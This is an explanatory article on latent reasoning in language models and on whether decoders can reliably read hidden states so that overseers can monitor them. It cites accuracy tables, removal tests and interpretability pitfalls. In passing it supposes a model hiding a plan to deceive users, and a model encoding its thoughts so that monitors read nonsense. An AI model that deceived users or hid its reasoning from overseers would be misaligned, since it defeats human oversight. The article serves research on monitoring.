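# What it would take to read an AI model's latent reasoning reliably and at scale

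## How a model can reason without writing words

Latent reasoning is multi-step computation that a language model carries out in its internal numerical states without writing it as text. In the better-known alternative, chain of thought, a model writes intermediate steps that a person can read, in ordinary language or equations, before it answers. Since late 2024, several research groups have built models that replace those written steps with vectors of numbers, or that run the same layers many times before producing each word. These models can answer faster than models that write everything down, but they leave less for a person to check. Researchers in a small new field are working on translating the models' internal states into a readable form.

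### What one pass through a model can do

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. The model turns each input token into a vector and passes it through a stack of layers. In every layer, an attention step brings in information from earlier positions in the text, a feed-forward step transforms the result, and each step adds its output to the vector it received. The vector at one position after one layer is called a hidden state. After the last layer, the model multiplies the hidden state at the last position by an output matrix to get a score for every token in the vocabulary. It converts the scores to probabilities, picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The largest version of GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, 48 layers and 1,600 numbers in each hidden state. The pseudonymous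 blogger nostalgebraist analyzes GPT-2 in *interpreting GPT* (2020).

A layer can do many operations in parallel, but operations that depend on one another have to happen in different layers, and the number of layers is fixed. For example, when five cups in a row are swapped repeatedly, each swap acts on the arrangement left by the previous one, so a model with a fixed number of layers cannot track the cups through a long enough list of swaps. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu et al., 2024) proves that a transformer with a fixed number of layers and fixed numerical precision can solve only problems in AC⁰, a class that circuits of fixed depth can handle. Tracking the cups is outside this class. Writing removes the limit, because a model that writes down the arrangement after every swap has only one swap to do in each pass. With T written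 steps, the same transformer can compute anything that a Boolean circuit of T gates can compute.

The benefit of writing out intermediate steps depends on how many steps the model writes. In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) show that a number of steps growing with the logarithm of the input length adds very little to what a transformer can compute. If the number grows in proportion to the input length, a transformer can simulate any finite-state machine. With a polynomial number of steps, transformers can solve exactly the problems solvable in polynomial time. Some of these differences rest on standard conjectures in complexity theory, and all of the results concern what a transformer could compute with some choice of weights, leaving open whether training finds those weights.

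A model gains the extra power by feeding an output back in as an input, and that output doesn't have to be a word. *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025) treats latent computation as another way of adding sequential steps. Words also limit how much information passes from one step to the next. In a model with a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens and a hidden state of 1,600 numbers, the choice of a token passes on less than 16 bits. Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues, who introduced the Coconut model in *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (2024), also criticize written chains as wasteful. They note that most tokens serve only fluency and a few require hard planning, yet a standard model spends nearly the same computation on each.

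### Feeding the hidden state back as the next input

Coconut is a continuous-thought model. Where an ordinary model would choose a word and read that word back in, a continuous-thought model takes its final hidden state and uses it directly as the next input. In the notation of Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues (2026), in *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations*, the rule has two lines:

h_t = F(x, e_1, …, e_t)

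e_(t+1) = g(h_t)

Here x is the question, F is the whole stack of layers, h_t is the final hidden state at the latest position, and g is either the identity or a small learned transformation. Each h_t that the model feeds back in is a latent thought. After K latent thoughts, the model returns to ordinary text and writes its answer.

Training is difficult because nobody has examples of correct latent thoughts for the model to imitate. Hao and colleagues start from written solutions and replace them with latent thoughts one step at a time. *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?* (Dilgren and Wiegreffe, 2026) uses the example of a word problem about three crosswords at 10 minutes each and eight sudokus at 5 minutes each. The written solution is 10 × 3 = 30, then 5 × 8 = 40, then 30 + 40 = 70. At first, the model learns to write all three equations. In stage one, latent thoughts replace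 the first equation and the model learns to write the other two. By stage three, it writes only the answer. In general, stage k replaces the first k written steps with k × c latent thoughts, where the experimenters choose c. A marker after the question switches the model into latent mode, and a second marker switches it back. Hao and colleagues found that using a fixed number of latent thoughts worked about as well as using a classifier to decide when to stop. Training is slow because n latent thoughts take n + 1 passes, one after another.

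The training loss counts only errors in the remaining text. Hao and colleagues stress that it does not push a latent thought to compress the sentence it replaced, only to help predict what comes later. This is a problem for anyone who wants to read these states, because nothing in training pushes the thought that replaced 10 × 3 = 30 to contain a recognisable 30, or to correspond to that step at all.

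Shen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *CODI*, blame the staged curriculum for Coconut's lower accuracy, arguing that the model forgets between stages, and they replace it with self-distillation. One model does two tasks on every problem. As teacher, it learns to write the full solution and the answer. As student, it produces six latent thoughts and then the answer. A further loss term pulls the student's hidden states towards the teacher's at a single token, the colon in "The answer is:", where the teacher's state has already drawn on the whole written solution:

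L = (1/M) Σ |h_teacher − h_student|, summed over all M layers

Only the student's side receives the correction. Shen and colleagues also remove the last written step from the teacher's text. Otherwise, the teacher could copy the result from that step, and the teacher's hidden state would carry little of the reasoning. In CODI, g is a two-layer network followed by a normalisation.

On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, a GPT-2 trained this way scores 43.7%, against 44.1% for one that writes its steps, 34.1% for Coconut and 19.1% for one that answers immediately. The gap to written reasoning is wider with Llama-3.2-1B, a larger base model from Meta, which scores 55.6% against 61.6%. *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) describes CODI's alignment as encouraging the latent thoughts to inherit the stepwise structure of the text. The alignment applies to one token that comes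 after all the thoughts, so any such inheritance is indirect.

### Running the same layers again

A recurrent-depth model, or looped transformer, makes the stack effectively taller by reusing it. The model applies a shared block of layers R to a state r times before it produces each token:

s_(i+1) = R(s_i, input)

Each pass through the repeated layers is called a loop. In *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025) trained Huginn-3.5B on about 800 billion tokens. The model has two layers that encode the text, a block of four that repeats, and two that turn the final state into probabilities. The state starts as random noise, and every loop receives the encoded text. Both choices help the state settle to the same result regardless of where it started. At 32 loops, the model runs 2 + 4 × 32 + 2 = 132 layers in sequence, though it has only eight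 distinct layers.

During training, Geiping and colleagues drew the number of loops, r, at random, with a mean of 32 and a long tail of higher values, and backpropagated through only the last eight loops. Two earlier runs had failed. In one, the hidden states became identical for every token. In the other, the model learned to ignore the incoming state, so it predicted text no better with 32 loops than with one.

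Because Huginn was trained with many values of r, users can change r afterwards without changing the weights, running a few loops on an easy question and dozens on a hard one. Each loop requires another full pass through the shared block (*LoopCoder-v2*, 2026). On GSM8K, Huginn's accuracy rises from 0% at one loop to 34.8% at 32, but in that test the model also writes out its steps. When Lu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Chain-of-Thought?*, instructed Huginn to give only the answer, accuracy rose from 3.1% at four loops to 4.9% at 32 and then stopped rising. The loops evidently help Huginn produce each written step far more than they replace the writing.

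The number of loops can also differ from token to token. Geiping and colleagues let Huginn stop once two successive loops gave nearly the same prediction. It then used an average of 3.5 more loops on questions about moral scenarios than on high-school mathematics.

*Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes Ouro, a pair of models that loop through their entire stack of layers. The stack has 24 layers in the 1.4-billion-parameter model and 48 in the 2.6-billion-parameter one. The text enters only once, as the starting state. Training used 7.7 trillion tokens and began with eight loops, but Zhu and colleagues cut the number to four after the loss spiked. The model makes a prediction after every loop, and a small exit gate uses the hidden state to compute λ_t, the probability of stopping at loop t if the model has not stopped earlier. The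 overall probability of stopping at loop t is then λ_t × (1 − λ_1) × … × (1 − λ_(t−1)), and the last loop gets whatever probability remains. At run time, the model stops once the accumulated probability passes a threshold that the user sets.

Without a countermeasure, such a gate learns to run every loop every time. Later loops predict slightly better, so the gate assigns them more probability, which gives them more training and improves them further. Zhu and colleagues counter this with a bonus for spreading the probability across loops. They then freeze the rest of the model and retrain only the gate, based on whether one more loop lowered the loss. *Adaptive Depth in Looped Transformers* (2026) also describes this retraining. With the retrained gate, the smaller Ouro model scores 66% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, using an average of 2.5 loops, compared with about 67% using all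 four.

The models can run more than four loops, but the extra loops soon stop helping. The scores below are percentages. The smaller base model was tested on MMLU, and the larger model, after further training on written reasoning, was tested on OlympiadBench, a set of competition problems.

| Loops | Ouro-1.4B, MMLU | Ouro-2.6B-Thinking, OlympiadBench |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41.2 | 19.0 |
| 2 | 60.4 | 68.6 |
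| 3 | 66.7 | 75.6 |
| 4 | 67.5 | 76.4 |
| 5 | 66.6 | 71.9 |
| 6 | 65.8 | 69.2 |
| 8 | 64.5 | 39.3 |

Zhu and colleagues found better evidence that loops carry out multi-step computation by training small models on nested modular arithmetic with no written steps. On expressions with 24 operations, three layers run once scored 11.0%, the same three layers looped four times scored 92.2%, and twelve separate layers scored 34.8%. Looping did not increase how much factual knowledge a model could store, which stayed near two bits per parameter.

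OrbitLM, from *Closing the Loop* (2026), is the same kind of model as Ouro and comes close to the smaller Ouro model on several mathematics and science tests, though it was trained on 5.2 times fewer tokens.

### Looking inside

A person or a program can scan a written chain of thought for signs that a model is going wrong or doing something harmful. The text is not always a faithful account of how the model reached its answer, but Aswal and colleagues consider it the main artefact overseers have. Latent reasoning replaces some or all of that text with hidden states, which whoever runs the model can access but nobody can read directly. At 32 loops, Huginn computes 132 vectors of 5,280 numbers for every token, close to 700,000 numbers, and no single one has an obvious meaning. The problem may already extend beyond research models. *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning* (Raschka,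 2026) discusses rumours that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra has a looped design.

Zhu and colleagues are more optimistic and argue that Ouro's successive states are more consistent with its final output than written reasoning is. Even if they are right, a state can shape the answer and still be unreadable to people. Simple summary statistics don't solve this problem either. *Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models* (2026) tracked how certain Ouro's predictions were at each loop and found that they were more certain under strong added noise than in undisturbed runs. A confident prediction therefore doesn't show that the computation behind it is intact.

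Researchers use decoders, which are procedures that turn a hidden state into something a person can read. A reading is the resulting statement about the model's reasoning.

The simplest decoder is nostalgebraist's logit lens. It takes a hidden state from partway through the computation, multiplies it by the output matrix as if it were the final one, and lists the top-ranked words. Given a sentence that breaks off at "an aut", GPT-2's middle layers rank the ending of "autoreceptor" first, and later layers settle on "autoregressive".

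A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to predict some fact from hidden states. For arithmetic problems such as 2 × 3 + 1, they could collect the states from thousands of similar problems and train a probe to predict the intermediate result, here 6. If the probe works on new problems, the states contain that information, though the model may not use it.

Activation patching tests whether a model uses the information in its internal states. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives the example of running a model on "The Louvre is in", saving its internal states, and then running it on "The Colosseum is in" with one saved state copied over. If the output moves from "Rome" towards "Paris", the model uses information about the landmark carried by that state.

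A dependable method for reading latent reasoning would have to meet five requirements. It must divide a continuous computation into correctly ordered steps. It must separate hypotheses when one hidden state holds several at once. Its readings must pass intervention tests, meaning that when researchers edit a state based on a reading, the model's output changes as the reading predicts. It must work for any number of loops, even when the number varies from token to token. It must also remain practical to run as the reasoning gets longer.

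## What a reliable reading has to deliver

Suppose a decoder lists 30 among the top words for a latent thought in the crossword and sudoku problem. A person could take this to mean that the number is somewhere in the hidden state, that the model relied on it, that the model would have failed without it, or that the reading covers everything important the model did. Evidence for one of these claims may not establish the others.

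### Present, used, necessary and complete

- Information is *present* in a hidden state if a decoder can find it there.
- It is *used* if changing it, while the rest of the state stays the same, changes the model's output.
- It is *necessary* if the output fails without it.
- A reading is *complete* if it leaves out nothing in the hidden states that affected the output. Researchers could then swap in any other state with the same reading and get the same output.

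A value can be present in a model's latent reasoning without determining its answer. In one problem that Dilgren and Wiegreffe gave to Coconut, Bailey receives $5 a week for eight weeks and ends up with $100, and the question is how much she had at the start. The correct answer is 100 − 40 = 60. Coconut answered 140, apparently because it added the 40, yet 60 was among the ten highest-ranked tokens at the answer position. When Coconut and CODI got an arithmetic problem wrong, the correct answer was still in the top ten between 46.5% and 56.0% of the time, depending on the model. Someone who already knew the solution and searched for it would therefore often find it even when the model answered incorrectly.

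*What Matters for Latent Reasoning with Flow Matching* (Ouali, Bulat and Tzimiropoulos, 2026) measured a similar gap. Its system, FLaRe, starts from random noise and refines it into a small block of numbers that represents a whole worked solution. The model answers from that block, and a separate decoder can expand the same block into written equations. In one version, the decoder's equations ended in the correct answer on 61.3% of GSM8K test problems, while the model itself answered only 50.7% correctly. So on at least a tenth of the problems, the decoder got the right answer from the block and the model did not. Part of the difference comes from the decoder, which writes its equations token by token and can correct small errors in the block as it does so, so the equations may show better reasoning than the model did.

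A model can also use information it doesn't need. Suppose it works out 10 × 3 in its first latent thought, but the layers at the answer position could also do the multiplication from the question. If researchers change the 30 in the thought to 50, the answer moves from 70 to 90, because the model uses the value in the thought when there is one. If they delete the thought, the model does the multiplication from the question and still answers 70. Editing the thought therefore suggests that the number matters and deleting it suggests that it doesn't, though both results are correct.

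Completeness is the hardest of the four to establish. In another of Dilgren and Wiegreffe's problems, Grayson recycles three cans at two cents each and five bottles at three cents each every week, and the task is to find his earnings over four weeks. Coconut correctly answered 84. The logit lens shows 6 and 15 in its latent thoughts, but not 21, the weekly total that the expected solution multiplies by four. The model may have computed (6 + 15) × 4 in a single step. Or it may have represented 21 in a form that the lens decoded incorrectly, since 210 and 2100 both appear near the end. Even if researchers proved that the answer fails without the 6 and the 15, this reading would not show how the model got from those numbers to 84.

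Presence and completeness depend on the choice of decoder, while use and necessity do not. The logit lens, for example, can show only single tokens from the model's vocabulary, so it can miss a multi-token number, or a quantity with no word for it, that the model uses. A failure to find something therefore applies only to the decoder used.

### False alarms and misses

A decoder is reliable, for a stated type of model and range of inputs, if researchers know its false-alarm rate and miss rate and both are low. Both rates are measured for a specific claim, such as "the fourth latent thought holds 40, and the answer depends on it". Among cases where the claim is false, the false-alarm rate is the share in which the decoder reports it. Among cases where the claim is true, the miss rate is the share in which the decoder leaves it out.

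The rates depend on the type of claim. In the Bailey problem, the same list of ten tokens could lead a reader to claim correctly that 60 is present, or to raise a false alarm by claiming that the model based its answer on 60. A decoder that is rarely wrong about what is present may still often be wrong about what the model uses.

Low error rates matter more when the behavior being detected is rare. Suppose one response in 10,000 involves a hidden plan to deceive the user, and a decoder catches every such case but has a false-alarm rate of 1%. In 10,000 responses, it would flag the one real case and about 100 responses with no such plan. An investigator would need another way to tell which flag was correct.

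To measure either rate, researchers need to know what the model did, and usually they don't. Small experiments substitute a gold trace, the known correct sequence of steps, but a model can reach the right answer by other steps. One question gives Bo 40 crabs, Monic four fewer than Bo, and Rani ten more than Monic, and asks for the total. The gold trace adds Bo's and Monic's crabs to get 76 before adding Rani's 46. Coconut's thoughts show 36 and 46 but not 76, and Dilgren and Wiegreffe conclude that it added all three numbers at once. A scorer that compares the reading with the gold trace would record a miss, even though the decoder may have reported every intermediate result the model computed. The scorer could also credit a reading that matches the gold trace only because the decoder or the experimenter supplied the expected steps.

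### What makes a hidden state worth reading

In *What Makes a Latent Thought Valid?*, Seddik and Fard (2026) ask when a latent thought can stand in for written reasoning. They propose four other properties, all of the hidden state itself: causality, minimality, separability and stability. They deliberately leave out interpretability, which they call "a property of an observer".

Let x be a question, u some written reasoning, v the text that follows, and T the latent thought that replaces u. Causality holds if the replacement makes no difference to what comes next:

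P(v | x, u) = P(v | x, T)

In Seddik and Fard's example, the question is whether 13 is prime, and u explains that no integer from 2 to 12 divides it. After T, the model should be exactly as likely to continue with "Therefore, 13 is prime" as it was after the written explanation. To measure this, they compute D(T), the average divergence between the model's next-token predictions in the two cases, and D(∅), the same divergence when nothing replaces the text. The share of the reasoning that the thought recovers is then

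R(T) = 1 − D(T) / D(∅)

which equals 1 for the written text and 0 for nothing at all.

Minimality requires T to keep as little information about the input as possible while keeping enough about the output. Formally, T should minimise I(X; T) subject to I(T; Y) ≥ I₀, where I is mutual information, X is the input, Y is the output and I₀ is the required amount of information about the output. If someone puts a sentence about *Hamlet* before the question about 13, a minimal thought leaves out the *Hamlet* sentence.

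Separability requires that two thoughts be distinguishable under some projection whenever they lead to outputs with different meanings. The questions "Is 13 prime?" and "Is 14 prime?" differ by one token, but they must produce distinguishable thoughts. Stability requires that two wordings of the same answer give the same thought. It also requires that a thought preserve the model's uncertainty. If the model answers yes in some samples and no in others, both answers should be recoverable from T.

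Seddik and Fard prove that no three of these properties imply the fourth. They also prove that, for a finite set of inputs, a set of thoughts has all four properties in their strict form exactly when it is "valid". In a valid set, thoughts can replace the text without changing what follows, and two contexts share a thought only if the model expects the same outputs from both.

These properties would help a reader, but none of them concerns whether a decoder can read the thoughts. If thoughts were fully minimal, they would carry nothing irrelevant to the output, which would close much of the gap between the information they contain and the information the model uses. If they were not separable, every decoder would miss some content, because it could not distinguish cases that end differently. Causality is related to completeness, but it can establish only that the thought T as a whole carries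 everything the written text contributed, not that a decoder extracts all of it. A model could scramble every thought with a fixed reversible code and unscramble it before use. All four properties would still hold, but the logit lens would return nonsense.

Seddik and Fard tested six methods. On GSM8K, CODI and SIM-CoT, a related method that also trains each latent step against the text of a written step, had every property except minimality. CoLaR, which trains a model to produce a compressed chain, had only separability and stability. The other three methods, which feed vectors back into ordinary models without further training, had none of the four properties. Their thoughts recovered about as much of the written reasoning as thoughts taken from a different question.

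To test minimality, Seddik and Fard asked each model to state the answer from the thought, and then to restate the question from it. The models recovered little of either. CODI's thoughts failed because the model could extract so little from them, and the failure doesn't show that they were full of irrelevant detail. The study also doesn't measure the part of stability that concerns wording. The published passes and failures are therefore based on approximate measures and establish less than the theorem does.

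Ouali and colleagues have a competing list, in which latent thoughts should be useful, diverse, explainable, refinable and efficient. Two of these bear on reading. "Explainable" takes the observer into account, since it requires the decoded steps to reflect reasoning that the answer actually follows. "Useful" means that a thought helps produce the correct answer and doesn't merely change it. But a thought that pushes a model towards a wrong answer, which is useless by this standard, may be the one an overseer most wants to see.

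### Whether the hidden steps do any work

If a model reaches the same answer without its latent thoughts, a reading of them may explain very little. Dilgren and Wiegreffe check for this before any decoding. They trained Coconut and CODI versions of GPT-2 Small and Llama-3.2-1B, each with six latent thoughts, on three sets of problems. GSM8k-Aug contains arithmetic word problems. PrOntoQA and ProsQA are logic tasks about invented categories. Given statements such as "Tom is a bompus" and "Every bompus is a wumpus", the model must work out which category Tom belongs to or whether a statement about him is true. PrOntoQA needs six steps, while ProsQA needs three to six but has more lines of inference that don't lead to the answer.

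For each problem, Dilgren and Wiegreffe inserted the marker that ends latent reasoning after zero to five thoughts and compared each answer with the one the model gave after all six. They recorded the earliest point from which the answer no longer changed. For comparison, they cut whole steps from the reasoning of models that write it out. The table gives the average percentage of its reasoning that each model needed before its answer stopped changing.

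| Base model and task | Written steps | Coconut | CODI |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, GSM8k-Aug | 99.3 | 69.0 | 53.6 |
| GPT-2, ProsQA | 97.7 | 0.0 | 4.0 |
| GPT-2, PrOntoQA | 47.1 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Llama, GSM8k-Aug | 90.6 | 22.5 | 37.7 |
| Llama, ProsQA | 74.7 | 0.0 | 0.7 |
| Llama, PrOntoQA | 54.7 | 0.0 | 0.7 |

On the logic tasks, the latent thoughts almost never changed the answer, while the text models needed 47% to 98% of their reasoning. This is hard to reconcile with Hao and colleagues' idea that Coconut solves ProsQA by searching many paths at once in its latent thoughts. Dilgren and Wiegreffe allow that the model may do some search while processing the question, or when the thoughts are present, but it does not need the thoughts to do well. The thoughts do matter on arithmetic, though with Coconut on Llama the answer stopped changing, on average, after fewer than a quarter of them.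 Results varied a lot between problems, with standard deviations of more than 30 points for the latent models on arithmetic.

Models can also settle on an answer early when they reason in text. *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* (2026) reports that when researchers force a model to answer partway through its written reasoning, the answer has often already stabilised, and that a large portion of the tokens come after the answer last changes. Dilgren and Wiegreffe's text models probably look more dependent on their steps because their chains are so short. The GPT-2 version wrote about 31 tokens per arithmetic problem, including the answer, which leaves little to cut.

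Coconut on GPT-2 scored 98.0% on ProsQA, against 76.0% for a model that answers immediately. Differences in training could explain this gap even if the latent thoughts do nothing. The model that answers immediately never saw the worked solutions, and the Coconut model made twice as many passes through the data. Dilgren and Wiegreffe removed these differences with a design from Cywiński and colleagues, training each model to answer immediately, write out the steps, or use latent thoughts. The training loss covers all three modes, and markers in the input select one at run time.

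When every mode had the same training, the advantage of latent thoughts on the logic tasks almost disappeared. Coconut scored 94.2% on ProsQA with or without latent thoughts on GPT-2, and 99.8% either way on Llama. CODI's latent and immediate answers differed in accuracy by at most 0.4 percentage points on either logic task. The original gain seems to have come from exposure to worked solutions during training, not from extra computation at run time.

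The results for arithmetic are less clear-cut. Compared with immediate answers, latent thoughts changed accuracy by −0.3 points for Coconut on GPT-2, +0.9 for Coconut on Llama, +5.9 for CODI on GPT-2 and −2.4 for CODI on Llama. Cywiński and colleagues had found a gain of 4.9 points for CODI on Llama. All of these changes are far smaller than the 24.7-point gap between Shen and colleagues' CODI and their model without reasoning. Written steps were more accurate than latent thoughts in all four cases, by 3.5 to 29.3 points.

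The early-stopping experiment, where thoughts did affect arithmetic answers, used a different model, which may explain the apparent conflict. A model also trained to answer immediately has a second way to solve the problem, which a model trained only to use latent thoughts may lack. Whether a thought is necessary therefore depends partly on what else the model has learned to do, so a result for one trained model may not hold for another with the same architecture.

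### Removing the thoughts, with controls

Aswal and colleagues ran a harsher version of the test. They trained separate Coconut and CODI models for arithmetic and for ProsQA, which they treat as a graph problem. They also trained two matched controls, each isolating one factor.

Pause-as-thought keeps Coconut's input format, staged training and thought positions, but replaces the fed-back hidden state with a learned vector that is the same for every question, so e_(t+1) no longer depends on h_t. The extra positions still give the model more computation, but it happens in parallel, so the chain of dependent steps does not get longer. If Pause-as-thought shows the same pattern as Coconut, the feedback can't have produced it.

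The other control keeps the feedback but changes the curriculum. It trains on Coconut's current stage in 70% of updates and on some other stage in the remaining 30%. A pattern that disappears in this model depends on the order of training. Aswal and colleagues also ran their decoders on two models that had not learned to use latent thoughts, the base model and one trained with written steps, to see what a decoder returns when there should be no latent thoughts to read.

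The removal test deleted all the thoughts at run time. Each entry below gives the percent accuracy with the thoughts, then without them.

| Model | Graph problems, GPT-2 | Arithmetic, GPT-2 | Arithmetic, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coconut | 98.0 → 97.8 | 35.7 → 7.7 | 33.2 → 12.1 |
| CODI | 79.6 → 79.8 | 41.8 → 24.8 | 44.6 → 23.5 |
| Pause-as-thought | 95.4 → 95.6 | 26.4 → 21.4 | 26.8 → 3.9 |
| Perturbed curriculum | 96.0 → 91.8 | 30.8 → 39.1 | 51.7 → 49.4 |

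The difference between tasks agrees with Dilgren and Wiegreffe's result. On graph problems, removing Coconut's thoughts changed whether it was right on one of 500 questions. On arithmetic, it got 391 of 1,319 questions right only with its thoughts and 21 right only without them.

The perturbed-curriculum model on GPT-2 became more accurate when its latent thoughts were removed. It solved 184 arithmetic problems only without them and 74 only with them. The model was still plainly using the thoughts, since their presence determined whether it was right on those 258 problems. One possible explanation is that its training had continued to include other stages of the curriculum, so it could go back to writing out its steps when the thoughts were removed. Its accuracy without them was 39.1%, close to the text model's 41.9%. On Llama, removing the thoughts slightly lowered accuracy, so little should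 be concluded from the improvement on GPT-2.

Large drops also need careful interpretation. With its thoughts deleted, Coconut on GPT-2 scored 7.7% on arithmetic, but Dilgren and Wiegreffe's GPT-2 scored 16.8% when they trained it to answer immediately. Deletion probably lowers the score both by removing information and by putting the model in a situation it never trained for. A drop also doesn't show what the thoughts contained. On Llama, Pause-as-thought lost 22.8 points, slightly more than Coconut, though it never feeds a hidden state back. A model can therefore depend heavily on the extra thought positions without passing a chain of results from one thought to the next.

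### Why surviving removal does not prove that a thought was idle

Aswal and colleagues argue that the graph results don't prove Coconut's thoughts do nothing on that task. Language models often have several circuits that can produce the same behaviour, and when one is missing, another may take over. Suppose that either of two routes is enough to produce the correct answer. Anyone who removed them one at a time would see no change and conclude that both were idle, yet the answer fails if both are removed. Deleting the thoughts therefore shows what the model can do without them, but not which route it took when they were there.

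Accuracy is also a coarse measure, because a thought can change the model's confidence without changing its top answer. Aswal and colleagues tested graph-problem thoughts with causal tracing, which restores saved states in a disturbed run. They found almost no effect when they restored full hidden states, but a small effect when they restored only the output of the attention steps. In GPT-2, they could also flip Coconut's graph answers by greatly amplifying the directions in a thought to which the loss is most sensitive. Strong amplification can push a model into states it would never reach by itself, so this is better evidence that the thoughts can influence the answer than that they normally do. Aswal and colleagues conclude that whether a model uses its thoughts is a matter of degree. On these graph problems the model seems to use them very little, and Dilgren and Wiegreffe's advice to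 look elsewhere for thoughts worth decoding still seems right.

The controls also show that the presence of a correct intermediate result in a model's thoughts is a poor guide to whether the model uses them. Aswal and colleagues applied the logit lens at every thought position and counted how often it returned a correct intermediate result. On GPT-2, the rate was 62.1% for Pause-as-thought and 41.5% for CODI, though removing the thoughts lowered CODI's score by more than three times as many points. The gap in rates somewhat overstates the difference between the two, because CODI's rate is 70% to 75% at alternate positions and almost zero at the others. The Llama figures are stronger evidence. The base model, which had no training in latent reasoning and an accuracy of 7.7%, had a rate of 30.7%, about the same as CODI's 30.2%. The perturbed-curriculum model was the most accurate of the latent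 models but had a rate of only 9.0%, even though removing its thoughts did some measurable harm.

Aswal and colleagues use "false interpretability" to describe the danger that a state contains something readable that looks like an explanation but has little to do with the answer. They recommend finding out where a thought influences the output before trying to interpret it. One difficulty with this approach is that the directions that matter most may not correspond to any word or number a person would recognise. But it stops researchers from treating a decoder's output as an explanation when an untrained model would have given them the same words.

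## Dividing continuous computation into steps

Researchers who know that a model uses its latent thoughts still have to work out where one reasoning step ends and the next begins. Written reasoning mostly avoids this problem because every step has to be reduced to tokens before the model can use it, as *The Weight of Silence* (2026), a study of latent reasoning in chess, points out. The token for 30 in "10 × 3 = 30" carries no trace of the 20 or the 300 that the model ranked lower. Symbols and line breaks separate one equation from the next, so a person can pick out a single step and check or replace it.

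A latent thought can hold a result, the numbers needed for the next calculation and the remains of an earlier one, all at different strengths, because it is not collapsed into a single token. The model finishes one thought or loop before it starts another, but the training described so far does not force the steps of its reasoning to line up with these boundaries. A decoder could therefore read every state correctly and still give a wrong account of the reasoning, by counting a value that persists through three states as three steps or two calculations in one state as a single step.

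### Candidate units and a test for them

The obvious unit is one latent thought in a continuous-thought model and one loop in a recurrent-depth model. A finer unit is one layer within a loop, which gives the smaller Ouro model 96 units per token at four loops. Researchers can also ignore the architecture and define a unit as a stretch of states whose content stays the same. They need a decoder to find these stretches, though, and its mistakes can put boundaries in the wrong place.

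A good unit should have an output that someone can state, such as "this stretch produces 40", and changing that output should change whatever depends on it and nothing else. In the problem about crosswords and sudokus, replacing 40 with 50 should change the total from 70 to 80 and leave the 30 unchanged. If the 30 also changes, the unit contains part of another step. If the total stays at 70, the model either has another copy of the 40 or doesn't use it.

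Dilgren and Wiegreffe ran a version of this test by editing the question. In one problem, Ali has 22 medals, Izzy has five fewer, and together they have a tenth of all the medals given out. The expected steps are 22 − 5 = 17, 22 + 17 = 39 and 39 × 10 = 390. In CODI on Llama, the logit lens showed 17 in the third latent thought and 39 in the fifth. When Dilgren and Wiegreffe changed the 10 to 20, both values stayed the same and the answer became 780. When they changed the 22 to 23, the values became 18 and 41 and the answer became 410.

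Both results match the expected steps. However, editing the question changes every place where the model stores the number, so the experiment can't show that the answer used the 39 in that thought. It also can't distinguish 22 + (22 − 5) from 22 + 22 − 5, because the two give the same total after any edit, although only the first computes 17 along the way. To tell these calculations apart, researchers would have to edit the thought itself.

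### The puzzle-time problem, state by state

Coconut on GPT-2 correctly answered 70 to the crossword and sudoku problem. It produced seven final hidden states, numbered 0 to 6, and fed the first six back in as latent thoughts. For each state, the table gives the relevant numbers near the top of the logit lens's list.

| State | Numbers near the top | Place in the expected solution |
|---|---|---|
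| 0 | 3, 10 | Inputs to 10 × 3 |
| 1 | 30 | Result of 10 × 3 |
| 2 | None | None |
| 3 | 5, 8 | Inputs to 5 × 8 |
| 4 | 40 | Result of 5 × 8 |
| 5 | 30 | Input to 30 + 40 |
| 6 | 70 | Result of 30 + 40 |

The states seem to show three steps in the right order, but the steps don't correspond to single thoughts. Three results occupy seven states, one state shows no result or input, and the 30 comes back four states after it first reaches the top. The 30 is already tenth on the list for state 0, so when the model "has" it depends on how far down the list one looks.

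The training schedule explains some of the spacing. Dilgren and Wiegreffe trained this model with two latent positions for every written step. The two positions that replaced 10 × 3 = 30 produce states 1 and 2, the next two produce states 3 and 4, and the last two produce states 5 and 6. Each result appears in its own pair, with 30 in the first state and the other results in the second. Someone who knew the schedule could cut this sequence in the right places. The schedule is less helpful for longer problems, because the expected solutions have up to eight steps but the model always has six latent positions. A model that learned latent reasoning without written solutions would have no such schedule.

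A readable result, such as the 70 in state 6, may come too late to affect the model's later computation. After producing state 6, the model takes the end marker as its next input and never feeds the state back. Later positions can attend to what the lower layers computed at state 6's position, but not to the final state that the lens reads.

### Storage and calculation in CODI

CODI seems to place its results in more regular positions. Cywiński and colleagues studied three-step arithmetic problems and found the first two results in the third and fifth latent thoughts, as in the medals problem. Dilgren and Wiegreffe report that Cywiński's team also used activation patching to confirm that the model depended on those values.

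*Scratchpad Thinking*, a 2025 workshop paper, proposes a general cycle for CODI in which even-numbered thoughts store numbers and odd-numbered thoughts perform the operations. In support of this, interfering with numerical features did the most damage at the even-numbered thoughts, and when the researchers forced the model to answer early, accuracy jumped after the odd-numbered thoughts. If this cycle is right, the natural unit in CODI is a pair of thoughts.

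An example from Dilgren and Wiegreffe fits the cycle but also shows why counting pairs would not be enough. Terry eats two yogurts a day for 30 days, and four yogurts cost $5, so the expected results are 60, 15 and 75. In CODI on GPT-2, the lens shows 60 in state 0 and 15 in states 2, 4 and 6. These states are all even-numbered, but three of them hold the same result, and 75 appears only when the model writes its answer. Dilgren and Wiegreffe did not find the same alternation in Coconut. In CODI on Llama, some thoughts held results and others didn't, but the two kinds did not clearly alternate.

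Aswal and colleagues asked whether CODI's training produces the alternation. When they read the GPT-2 models with the logit lens, they found a similar alternation in Coconut, the perturbed-curriculum control and a model trained only to write out its steps, though the alternation varied in strength and timing. On Llama, CODI's strict alternation disappeared. They suggest that the pattern could come from fine-tuning on written solutions or from how they set up the probing.

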